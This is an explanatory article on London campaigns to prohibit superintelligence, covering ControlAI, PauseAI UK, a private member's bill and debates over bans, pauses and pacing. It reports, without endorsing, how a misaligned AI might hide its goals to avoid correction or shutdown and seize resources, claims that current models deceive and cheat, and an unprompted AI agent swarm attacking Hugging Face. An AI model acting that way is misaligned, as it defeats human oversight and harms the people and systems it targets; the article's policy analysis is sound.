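# ControlAI, PauseAI UK and the London campaigns to prohibit superintelligence

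## Who the campaigners are and how they came together in London

In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to make it illegal to develop artificial superintelligence in the United Kingdom. ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group in London, drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

ControlAI is the best known of a few London campaigns that have tried since 2023 to persuade British politicians to support a ban on superintelligence. PauseAI UK works alongside it, mostly through marches and open letters, and calls for a halt to training the most capable AI systems. Some of ControlAI's staff also founded Torchbearer Community, a volunteer network. The campaigners share the belief that AI companies are on course to build something that could kill everyone. Most technology policy lobbyists do not believe this, or at least do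 not put it first.

### Superintelligence and the argument about extinction

Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for AI at roughly the human level. Some definitions add that the system would improve itself. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a report on a warning from Meta's chief AI officer, uses one of these. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, an AI that can do the work of AI researchers can help build a successor that does the work better, and the cycle repeats. People who worry about superintelligence therefore often expect it to follow quickly after human-level AI.

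*Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI's home page as of August 2026, defines superintelligence in terms of power, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A program might beat every living mathematician and still have no way to affect a bank, a laboratory or a power station. It would be some way towards superintelligence on the usual definition, but ControlAI's definition would exclude it until it could turn its skill into power over people.

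Legal drafting has pushed the definition further in the same direction. A 2026 amendment on which the group advised, quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, describes systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This wording may appeal to lawyers because a court would struggle to decide whether a machine is cleverer than people at nearly everything. It might find it easier to decide what the machine could do to a country, though that would be hard to prove before anyone has built the machine.

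The argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction starts with how AI is built. Developers train modern AI systems on enormous quantities of data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they do not know in detail why a system acts as it does. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in an endorsement in ControlAI's *Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk*, an earlier version of the home page, that developers "do not understand what they are building". If such a system acquired goals its makers did not intend and could out-think them, it would have reason to hide those goals, since people who noticed would try to correct it or switch it off. It would also have reason to gather resources, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them. It could wipe out humans without bearing them any ill will, because they were in the way or depended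 on things it wanted for something else. ControlAI adds that no method exists to contain or control a superintelligence and that one could arrive before 2030. It also says the danger would be the same wherever one was built, and so regards a ban in one country as only a beginning.

The case for a ban depends mostly on the claim about control, and ControlAI's own endorsers do not all make the same claim. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that humans cannot control what they cannot comprehend, which supports a ban with no end date. Russell objects to the lack of any concrete plan and wants regulation that reduces the risk to an acceptable level, a standard somebody might one day meet. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, says in the same collection of endorsements that superintelligence would first have to be safe,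 controllable and wanted by the public. Russell's and Aguirre's views support a ban only until their conditions are met, so a politician who signs up because of Russell's endorsement has not necessarily accepted Yampolskiy's conclusion.

There are only personal estimates of how likely the disaster is. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, Common Dreams reports. Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's AI models behave as intended, wrote in a 2026 post that he personally thought it was above 10 per cent within a decade, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Nobody could measure these figures, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. Still, a much smaller risk would be intolerable in an aircraft, and neither man has an obvious motive to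 exaggerate on ControlAI's behalf.

The British government's experts have given a more cautious warning. According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the prime minister told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that tests advanced models, believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. This matches the middle step of the campaigners' argument but does not go as far as extinction.

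### From Conjecture to ControlAI

The people behind ControlAI came from the circle around Conjecture, an AI company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in London in 2022. Leahy and Black had worked together in EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built language models and released them for free. Conjecture was an investor-backed start-up whose main research problem was AI safety. Its founders built AI systems while warning publicly that their industry might lead to catastrophe.

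Andrea Miotti worked at Conjecture before he founded ControlAI in 2023, and he is still ControlAI's chief executive. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* mentions Conjecture when introducing him. Leahy later took a role at ControlAI.

TechRadar reports that ControlAI and Conjecture are linked by past employment. This link shows shared ideas and acquaintances, and very probably a shared view of the danger, but it is not evidence that Conjecture owned, funded or directed ControlAI. ControlAI can loosely be said to have "spun out" of Conjecture, though in business a spin-out usually means that a parent company moves staff, property or shares into a new firm, often keeping a stake in it. The distinction has some practical importance, because a campaign to restrict AI companies would look rather different if an AI company controlled it.

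ControlAI's *Privacy Policy* gives the registered name as Secure Future Research Ltd, "doing business as ControlAI". "Ltd" marks a private company whose members have limited liability. ControlAI calls itself a "non-profit", which is not a legal form in Britain. Many non-profits are companies limited by guarantee, which have no shareholders and whose rules normally keep any surplus inside the organisation, but a company with shares can also use "Ltd". Neither label makes an organisation a charity. Charities in England and Wales may campaign on matters connected with their purposes, but they may not exist for a political purpose, such as changing the law. A body whose main aim is a new Act of Parliament would therefore be poorly suited to charitable status.

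The same privacy notice gives some idea of the company's daily work. The data it collects about supporters include their contact details, their constituency and their political opinions, which British data protection law treats as sensitive. ControlAI uses the constituency to route messages to the right lawmaker, and it pays a contractor to print and post letters that supporters write. It keeps this data because its method depends on reaching particular politicians through their constituents.

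ControlAI said that in 2025 it had a team of fewer than 15 people and a small budget. With that team, it was working in Britain while starting up in the United States, Canada and Germany. The headcount is more informative than the description of the budget, which comes from a post that also invited donors to get in touch, so ControlAI had a reason to present itself as thrifty.

ControlAI's best-known backer is Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names him among the group's supporters but gives no amount for his support, so it is hard to judge how far ControlAI depends on him. If he covers most of its costs, he could end the group by withdrawing his support.

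ControlAI relies on meetings for most of its influence. It says it began systematically briefing British lawmakers in November 2024, and by August 2026 it claimed to have briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries and to have the support of over 125 in the UK. An earlier version of its home page gave these figures as more than 300 and over 100. The supporters' names are public, so anyone can check them, but the number of briefings is the group's own count. In its *2025 Impact report*, ControlAI said it aimed to expand in the United States and open in every other country of the G7, the club of large, rich democracies. The campaign began with a handful of people in London, and its plan to expand abroad is consistent with its view that superintelligence would be equally dangerous wherever it was built.

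### PauseAI UK and the volunteers

PauseAI UK is the British arm of PauseAI, an international movement that Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started in the Netherlands in 2023. Joseph Miller was the British group's director in 2025. PauseAI UK brings together people willing to protest in the street, whereas ControlAI has professional staff who request meetings. PauseAI UK's demand also appears more modest than a prohibition of superintelligence. A pause would temporarily halt the training of the most capable systems until developers or governments met certain conditions, while a prohibition would make it illegal to build one particular kind of system.

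Its marches are the best indication of the size of its following. More than 300 people joined one in February 2026, and hundreds came to another in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. These are tiny crowds for London, where the largest demonstrations draw hundreds of thousands, but respectable for a cause that barely existed as a public movement in 2022. Turnout is a poor guide to membership or money, since some people march once and never return while others donate monthly without marching.

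The marchers Yeni Şafak quotes make much the same argument as ControlAI. One of them, Chris, 33, distinguished the risk of extinction from worries about cyber security, which he also thought important. He conceded twice that he sounded like science fiction. Campaigners in this field constantly meet that reaction, which partly explains why ControlAI puts so much effort into endorsements from professors and former defence secretaries.

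The route of the February march also suggests why London suits such a campaign. According to Yeni Şafak, the marchers set out from OpenAI's offices and walked through King's Cross to those of Google and Meta. Few cities outside California have so many of the leading AI companies within walking distance of one another, and in London the national parliament is also a short Underground ride away.

Torchbearer Community is the most loosely organised of the three, a network of volunteers rather than a lobbying office. Some ControlAI staff founded it, so the two groups overlap in people, as Conjecture and ControlAI do, but it is not a department of ControlAI. ControlAI also has its own volunteers and invites supporters to join its Citizens Chapters, local groups for people who want to do more than send one email to their MP.

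### Ministers, backbenchers and the fate of private bills

All of these groups want Parliament to act, and Parliament mostly does what the government wants. The House of Commons has 650 members of Parliament (MPs), each elected by one constituency. The House of Lords consists of unelected peers, who can revise and delay bills but cannot in the end defeat a determined Commons majority. The prime minister, normally the leader of the party with the most seats in the Commons, appoints ministers from both houses.

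Backbenchers, the MPs who hold no post in the government or in the opposition's leadership team, can publicly support almost any cause. Ministers must defend government policy in public or resign, under a convention called collective responsibility. A list of parliamentary supporters will therefore contain hardly any serving ministers unless the government already agrees with the cause. Former ministers are much easier to recruit. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that 15 of them signed a letter supporting Sobel's bill. They know how departments work and can get journalists' attention, but they no longer decide what goes into the government's programme.

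A bill becomes law by passing through a fixed series of stages in each house. First reading is a formality. At second reading, members debate the principle and can vote the bill down. A committee then goes through the text clause by clause, and the whole house considers the result. After a third reading, the bill moves to the other house, which repeats the process. The government controls most of the parliamentary time. A private member's bill, which comes from an MP who is not a minister, has to compete for time on usually thirteen Fridays a session, when many MPs are away in their constituencies.

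Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law at a busy time of day. Bills introduced this way wait in the Friday queue behind those from an annual ballot of MPs. If the House has not reached a bill by the end of Friday's business, one member can stop it going further that day by calling out "object", and a government whip (an MP who manages the party's votes) usually does.

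A housing bill from the autumn of 2026 shows how a bill with support from several parties can still fail without ministers' consent. Andrew George, a Liberal Democrat, wanted owners to seek planning permission before turning a home into a second or holiday home. He introduced the bill on 3 November, and it stalled at second reading on a Friday the same month. In ABC Money's *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading* (2026), George blames ministers, who had told him that the bill was unnecessary and his proposals unworkable. He had supporters from Labour, the Greens and his own party, and could point out that a Labour government had brought in the same policy in Wales.

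Some private members' bills become law, as the Abortion Act 1967 did because the government of the time gave it extra hours of debate. Without such help, the purpose is usually publicity, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) observes of private members' bills in general. Backbenchers and peers can also propose an amendment to a government bill already going through Parliament. The government will usually have the votes to defeat the amendment in the Commons, but a minister must respond to it.

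### Labour's promise and two prime ministers

One advantage for the campaigners is that the governing party had already promised part of what they want. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Labour won and Keir Starmer became prime minister, but no such bill appeared. More than a year later, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article on a news site for party members, attributed the delay to competing priorities and urged the government to keep its word by making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal.

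Labour's manifesto committed the party to binding regulation of companies that build powerful AI but did not mention a prohibition. A government can impose binding legal duties, such as a duty to test a model before release, without forbidding anything, whereas a prohibition would rule out superintelligence altogether. The campaigners can therefore fairly accuse Labour of breaking a promise to regulate, but not a promise to ban. Under Starmer, the technology department told critics that existing regulators already covered AI, each in its own sector, City AM reported.

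Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. There was no general election, because a governing party's new leader becomes prime minister and the same MPs keep their seats. Writing for the website PoliticsHome that month, Sobel was encouraged that AI policy was now represented in Cabinet and that Britain would chair the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies, in 2027. By September the new government had said that it did not support his bill, and it had not produced an AI bill of its own. According to the commentary on Mondaq, the next King's Speech, when a government announces its planned laws, is not expected before late 2027.

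## What the campaigners want: prohibition, a pause or a slower pace

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, the short text that politicians sign, does not mention a ban either. It notes that Nobel Prize winners and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It praises specialised AI for its uses in science and medicine, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised. A Labour MP would only need to agree with the party's manifesto to sign it.

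Miotti wants much more. When the number of signatories passed 100 in December 2025, he said that countries should prohibit superintelligence and start work on an international agreement to halt it everywhere (Friedman, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, 2025). He also wanted limits on its precursors, meaning the resources, techniques and capabilities that could contribute materially to building it. A signature on the campaign statement is therefore evidence that a lawmaker supports regulation, but support for a ban has to be established from other evidence, such as the September 2026 letter backing Sobel's bill. ControlAI has never hidden its larger aim, and it published a plan for achieving it in 2024, the year it began briefing lawmakers.

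### The plan in *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path* assumes that advanced AI could wipe out humanity and sets out a three-phase plan to prevent that for at least twenty years. Under Phase 0, Safety, countries would immediately set up laws and institutions strict enough to stop anyone from developing superintelligence during that time. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions so that the national measures survive rivalry between governments and rogue developers' attempts to evade them. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists learn how to measure intelligence and how to build powerful AI that stays under human control. ControlAI thus presents the ban as a way to reach very capable AI later and more safely, which depends on the research succeeding.

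Phase 0 would forbid four capabilities, and ControlAI repeats them in its policy brief for Britain, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It would ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. It would also ban "unbounded" AI, for which developers cannot make a robust safety case (a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the system cannot do certain dangerous things). AI systems would be forbidden to break out of the environment their developers set for them, or to reach outside systems, even with permission, if the regulator considers the access unsafe. They would also be forbidden to improve or develop other AI systems.

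The rule against AI improving AI would probably cost the industry most. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies, including his own, have already begun using AI to build the next generation of models. Enforcing ControlAI's rule would therefore stop current practice. A blogger, starship006 (2024), had called the four conditions fairly costly and their enforcement likely to be unpopular. ControlAI tried to limit the cost by aiming the rule at "found" systems, meaning those that emerge from mathematical optimisation instead of from a programmer's code. That spares most ordinary software, but not ChatGPT or its rivals, which developers produce in this way.

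ControlAI wants to enforce the limits by licensing computing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Under the British brief, a developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and would have to submit a plan for reducing the risks, including a way to shut the system down. Data centres and cloud providers able to perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. Developers who build products on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the product added no significant capability.

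A data centre running continuously at 10^17 FLOP per second would need a little over three years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The compute licence would therefore apply to many sites that could not train a leading model by themselves in a reasonable time. That makes some sense if a developer might combine several sites to avoid detection, but it also means more inspections and paperwork for companies that have no interest in superintelligence.

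ControlAI would turn AISI from an adviser into a regulator with statutory powers. A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of models or applications. *A Narrow Path* proposes harsher penalties. A national regulator could stop a training run, permanently revoke a licence, prosecute individuals and, in an extreme case, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

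Phase 1 depends on a treaty that commits countries to common limits. It also includes GUARD, a joint international research project, so that governments that give up their own race have something to share. Miotti had earlier co-written *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which contains a draft treaty that borrows from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson T (2025) looked for weaknesses in the later plan's six policies and reported vague definitions and too few incentives for states to sign. ControlAI still builds on the plan. Its *Designing the DIP* describes the Direct Institutional Plan, the group's strategy of briefing everyone relevant in the democratic process, as an application of the principles in *A Narrow Path*.

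### Why *The Compendium* concludes that companies will not stop

*The Compendium*, a second document from 2024, explains why ControlAI's circle puts so little trust in the industry. Miotti, Chris Scammell, Adam Shimi and two of Conjecture's founders, Leahy and Alfour, wrote it to put their whole view of the race towards human-level AI in one place, because they thought the debate lacked a complete statement of it.

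Leahy and colleagues describe the leading AI developers as ideologically motivated companies racing to build machines smarter than people, with money from big technology firms and growing interest from governments. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), Leahy connected this motivation with a technical problem. He said that AI is "grown, not written", and that nobody has a science of intelligence that would predict what a more capable system will do. By this argument, companies that cannot predict what their products will do, and that believe in their mission too strongly to wait, will keep going until someone outside stops them. As a remedy, Leahy and colleagues mainly propose public argument and pressure on institutions.

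*The Compendium*'s claim about ideology affects the choice of policy. If companies were only after profit, making them pay for the damage they cause might be enough to slow them down. People who believe they are fulfilling humanity's destiny may accept almost any fine. But ordinary competition explains much of the same behaviour. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit, according to *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* by Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister who supports ControlAI. Hassabis sounds more worried about losing if he stops first than driven by ideology. A rule that binds every company would deal with the problem in either case, so the case for legislation holds even if *The Compendium* is wrong about motives.

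### Prohibition, pause and pacing

Suppose a company wants to train a model with ten times the computing power of its last one, and nobody expects the result to be superintelligent. A law that prohibited only superintelligence would allow this. PauseAI would not let the company start. Amodei would let it train the model after a risk assessment, then make it wait before using the model to build a better one. Journalists and politicians often call all three policies a "pause". In one short article, Hunt writes of a moratorium, a prohibition "for the foreseeable future" and pausing work.

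ControlAI says it wants to prohibit superintelligence and leave other AI alone. Its fuller programme, *A Narrow Path*, would go much further, since the company in the example would need a training licence and could not use its existing AI to help develop the new model. In practice, the programme might slow the leading companies about as much as a pause would, at least until they found another way to work.

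The demand for a pause goes back to March 2023, when *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. PauseAI kept the idea but dropped the end date. Its October 2024 proposal was still for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, to last until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). By February 2025 it had replaced GPT-4 with "the most powerful general AI systems" and added the word "temporary" (PauseAI, 2025). The new wording will not go out of date as quickly, since companies were by then selling several models stronger than GPT-4.

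PauseAI's supporters believe that individual countries can and should pause at once, but they do not expect any to do so. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* explains that the first company or country to build a new AI stands to gain too much money or power. They therefore want a treaty, and cite the international agreements on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Both are encouraging examples, though no country could expect to gain a decisive advantage over all others by keeping blinding lasers or CFCs.

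The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, lies between these positions. It calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories also included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

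One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the Statement calls for a ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. The contrast is fair, because the 2023 letter named a period of months. The Statement differs less from PauseAI's proposal, since PauseAI's pause would also last until people know how to proceed safely and have democratic control. The main difference is that the Statement's signatories would halt work on superintelligence, while PauseAI would halt the training of the strongest general models, whether or not those models are near superintelligence.

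The Statement does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, how large a majority of the public would count as strong, or whether one country's voters could consent on behalf of the rest. The phrase "not lifted before" also allows a government to keep the ban after both conditions are met. Scientists can sign whether they expect the control problem to be solved within ten years or never, which probably helped the organisers collect such a mixed list of names.

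Amodei's September 2026 essay takes a different position. He wants AI companies to keep training more capable models, but more slowly, and he gives two reasons. Progress had become much faster since about that summer because AI was playing a growing role in building its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking it to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

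Competing companies that agree to hold back a product may break competition law. Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants would need help from governments. By November, American lawyers were advising on the problem, as Seul, Kully and Serafino did in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026).

He was more specific in a sequel on 30 November, asking for laws that would require risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model, when it starts using one internally and before release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Government-approved bodies would test and audit the models, independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and the authorities could block the training or use of a model that failed the safety standards for its level of capability. After a large jump in capability, a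 company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait.

Anthropic itself also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and began a trial in which it keeps each new frontier model out of research on stronger models for 14 days. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before it listed its shares. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so the delay was probably real, but it is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if waiting became expensive.

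### Miotti's case against slowing down

Shortly after the September essay, Miotti rejected pacing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, writing that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". He argues that no human could control a superintelligence, so reaching it slowly would lead to the same outcome as reaching it fast. He wants governments to prohibit it worldwide while other AI development continues, including for defence.

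The argument holds if nobody uses the extra time to learn anything, or if a slowdown holds back research on control as much as research on capability, leaving the gap between them as wide as before. Amodei disputes both points. He argues that a delay in 2023 would have been of little use because the models were too weak, and that trying to make future AI safe by studying them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His 14-day rule exempts safety research for the same reason, though Anthropic decides which work counts as safety.

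ControlAI's own plan also weakens Miotti's claim. Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* is meant to hold off superintelligence for twenty years while researchers develop a science of intelligence, which makes sense only if time helps. Extra time would also give governments a chance to negotiate the prohibition Miotti wants. "Nothing" is therefore too strong. He could more reasonably say that Amodei's slowdown is too short and might end before anyone has solved the problem.

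Simple arithmetic supports this weaker claim. If a company produced a new generation of AI every six months, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about nine months, and three years would bring four generations instead of six. Unless researchers solved the control problem in that time, the company would still reach superintelligence without a solution. The part of Amodei's plan that could prevent this is the power to block models that fail a safety standard. If the standard required developers to prove they could control a superintelligence, the rule would amount to a ban until someone could do so.

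Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes a position between those of the two men. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and that, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that safe development is possible. The dispute depends on that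 belief, which nobody has yet tested on a system more capable than its makers.

### Objections to a ban

Parliament would have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) uses the usual definition, based on mental work, which a court would struggle to apply. By the time a machine plainly met that definition, a ban would be too late. ControlAI's limit on "general tasks" has the same weakness. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti acknowledged that there is no science for measuring intelligence.

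Supporters of a ban have two ways round this. One is to break the idea into parts, as Aguirre (2025) does in *Keep the Future Human*, which locates the danger in the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be highly intelligent, but it is neither general nor autonomous, so the ban would not cover it. The other way is to regulate something measurable that a superintelligence would probably need, such as computing power. *Appendix B* of the same essay gives example limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model. Aguirre's training limit is a hundred times ControlAI's threshold, but he would prohibit any training run that exceeded it, whereas ControlAI would only require the developer to apply for a licence.

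Any such limit on computing power will go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount and can improve a finished model's performance by letting it compute for longer on each question. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would restrict more harmless work. Sobel's bill instead defines superintelligence by its power to escape or overcome human authority.

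British law contains one good precedent for banning something before it is possible, and it comes from fertility treatment, a field that Hunt mentions. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it illegal to keep a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, more than two decades before scientists could keep one alive for nearly that long. A limit set in days also has the advantage of being easy to understand and measure.

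Even a well-drafted ban would need inspectors who could detect violations. The most detailed scheme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, check what their owners use them for and forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. Chips are suited to monitoring because developers need many of them, in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. According to the paper, the scheme would have been technically sufficient when it was written, but better methods could undermine it and the political will does not exist. One of its authors also concedes in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI from dangerous AI.

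Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scheme for slowing AI down, though the same inspections could be used to enforce a ban. The United States could confirm that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were in places it could audit, and China could do the same in America. A country with two million advanced chips could still hide up to 30,000, enough for a serious secret project. Commenters on *AI 2040 Plan A* disagree over whether a small laboratory might find a new method that needs far less computing power. If one did, inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as count chips, which is much harder in a free country.

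China or the United States might build a superintelligence anyway. Amodei gives this as one reason not to stop, since he does not want authoritarian states to build one first. Hunt answers that no government has an interest in losing control of its own military systems, and that rivals agreed to reduce nuclear weapons during the Cold War. His reply is strongest if leaders believe that a superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it, because a leader who expected to stay in control would have a strong incentive to cheat.

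Miotti's answer has hardened since 2024. *A Narrow Path* expressed hope for a response that countries would coordinate without anyone imposing it. In September 2026 he wrote that a ban "does not mean a global regulator", and proposed a coalition of strong countries that would ban superintelligence at home and make sure nobody else built it. They would start with agreements between pairs of countries, backed by deterrence and the West's control over advanced chips. This proposal is more realistic about how states behave, but that control will weaken as China learns to make its own chips, and threats could make the rivalry worse. China's regulators also answer to the Communist Party, so the independent national regulator in *A Narrow Path* would be hard to reproduce there.

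Britain faces a more basic difficulty because a British ban would not bind laboratories in California. It would directly affect companies working in the UK, and campaigners value it mainly as an example to other governments. Sobel's bill would therefore also require ministers to seek an international agreement. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that, by the day he introduced the bill, members of Congress were proposing a ban in the United States too.

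Opponents also argue that a ban would harm the sick and the poor. The American investor Marc Andreessen has written that attempts to slow AI down "will cost lives", Friedman notes, and Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls the proposed ban potentially dangerous. Amodei takes this concern seriously too. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The campaigners reply that specialised AI can deliver much of this without the danger. A prohibition of superintelligence alone would indeed leave medical software untouched, but the wider restrictions in *A Narrow Path*, like PauseAI's halt, would hold back the successors to today's general models, which also help scientists. Some patients would probably die waiting for cures that the restrictions had delayed. Whether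 the delay is justified depends on how large the risk of extinction is.

Many people find that risk too speculative to justify a criminal law or even a licence. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) compared superhuman AI with things whose effects are better known, such as corporations and human intelligence, and got starting estimates for extinction by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He concluded that these comparisons give a non-speculative reason for concern, though most of them do not make disaster more likely than not. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), odds like those Hinton and Hubinger have given startled the public in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning.

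In the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents worked together against a target nobody had given them, which makes loss of control less speculative. The attack did not show that such agents could kill anyone. But by the standards that legislators apply to aircraft, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of everyone dying would easily justify licensing and inspection. Justifying a worldwide ban that delayed cures and was backed by threats would take a higher probability, or at least more confidence that the ban would work.

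## The first campaigns: the Bletchley summit, the EU AI Act and deepfakes

ControlAI spent its first year pursuing narrower goals than a worldwide ban. It began in October 2023, a few weeks before the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, had invited governments and AI companies to discuss the dangers of the most advanced systems.

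### Responsible scaling at Bletchley

The group used the summit to attack "responsible scaling policies", in which a company promises to test its models as they grow, and to add safeguards or pause if the tests find certain dangerous abilities. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* says that these policies only look cautious and would leave companies free to make their models more powerful "without limits or guardrails".

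Under a scaling policy, a company carries on until its own tests give it a reason to stop. In *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper written with the summit in mind, Miotti and his colleague Akash Wasil proposed that a company should instead have to present evidence, before a critical experiment, that its model kept the risk of extinction below an acceptable threshold. They thought this risk came chiefly from scaling, by which they meant building ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems. Their rule would protect the public better if tests often miss what a model can do. But since nobody can calculate that risk, the rule would probably have halted the largest training runs.

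ControlAI ran a larger campaign in London than Campaign for AI Safety (2023), another small group, which was paying for a few billboards of its own. ControlAI also commissioned a YouGov poll in which 74 per cent of British respondents thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human abilities, and 60 per cent supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. ControlAI's website lists eight pieces of press coverage from late October 2023, including an article by Miotti in the Daily Mail and tabloid headlines about a one-in-four chance that AI would destroy humanity.

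ControlAI claims to have "reversed" an endorsement of scaling policies, but at most it kept a phrase out of the summit's communiqué. It says that Sunak would not use the term even when asked, and that the communiqué did not endorse the policies. The communiqué did leave them out, but 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, had to agree on its wording, and they might well have avoided the companies' own slogan anyway. The British government had also published guidance just before the summit with a section on "responsible capability scaling". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish much the same kind of policy.

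The group also lists among its achievements a speech in which Sunak recognised AI as a major extinction risk. But he had discussed "existential threats" with the heads of AI companies in May 2023, five months before ControlAI started.

### Foundation models in the EU AI Act

ControlAI next campaigned in Brussels, where the European Union was finishing its AI Act. The dispute was over foundation models, general-purpose models that underlie products such as ChatGPT and that other companies adapt for their own uses. France, Germany and Italy wanted to replace binding rules for these models with "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, blamed their position on pressure from two European developers, Aleph Alpha and Mistral.

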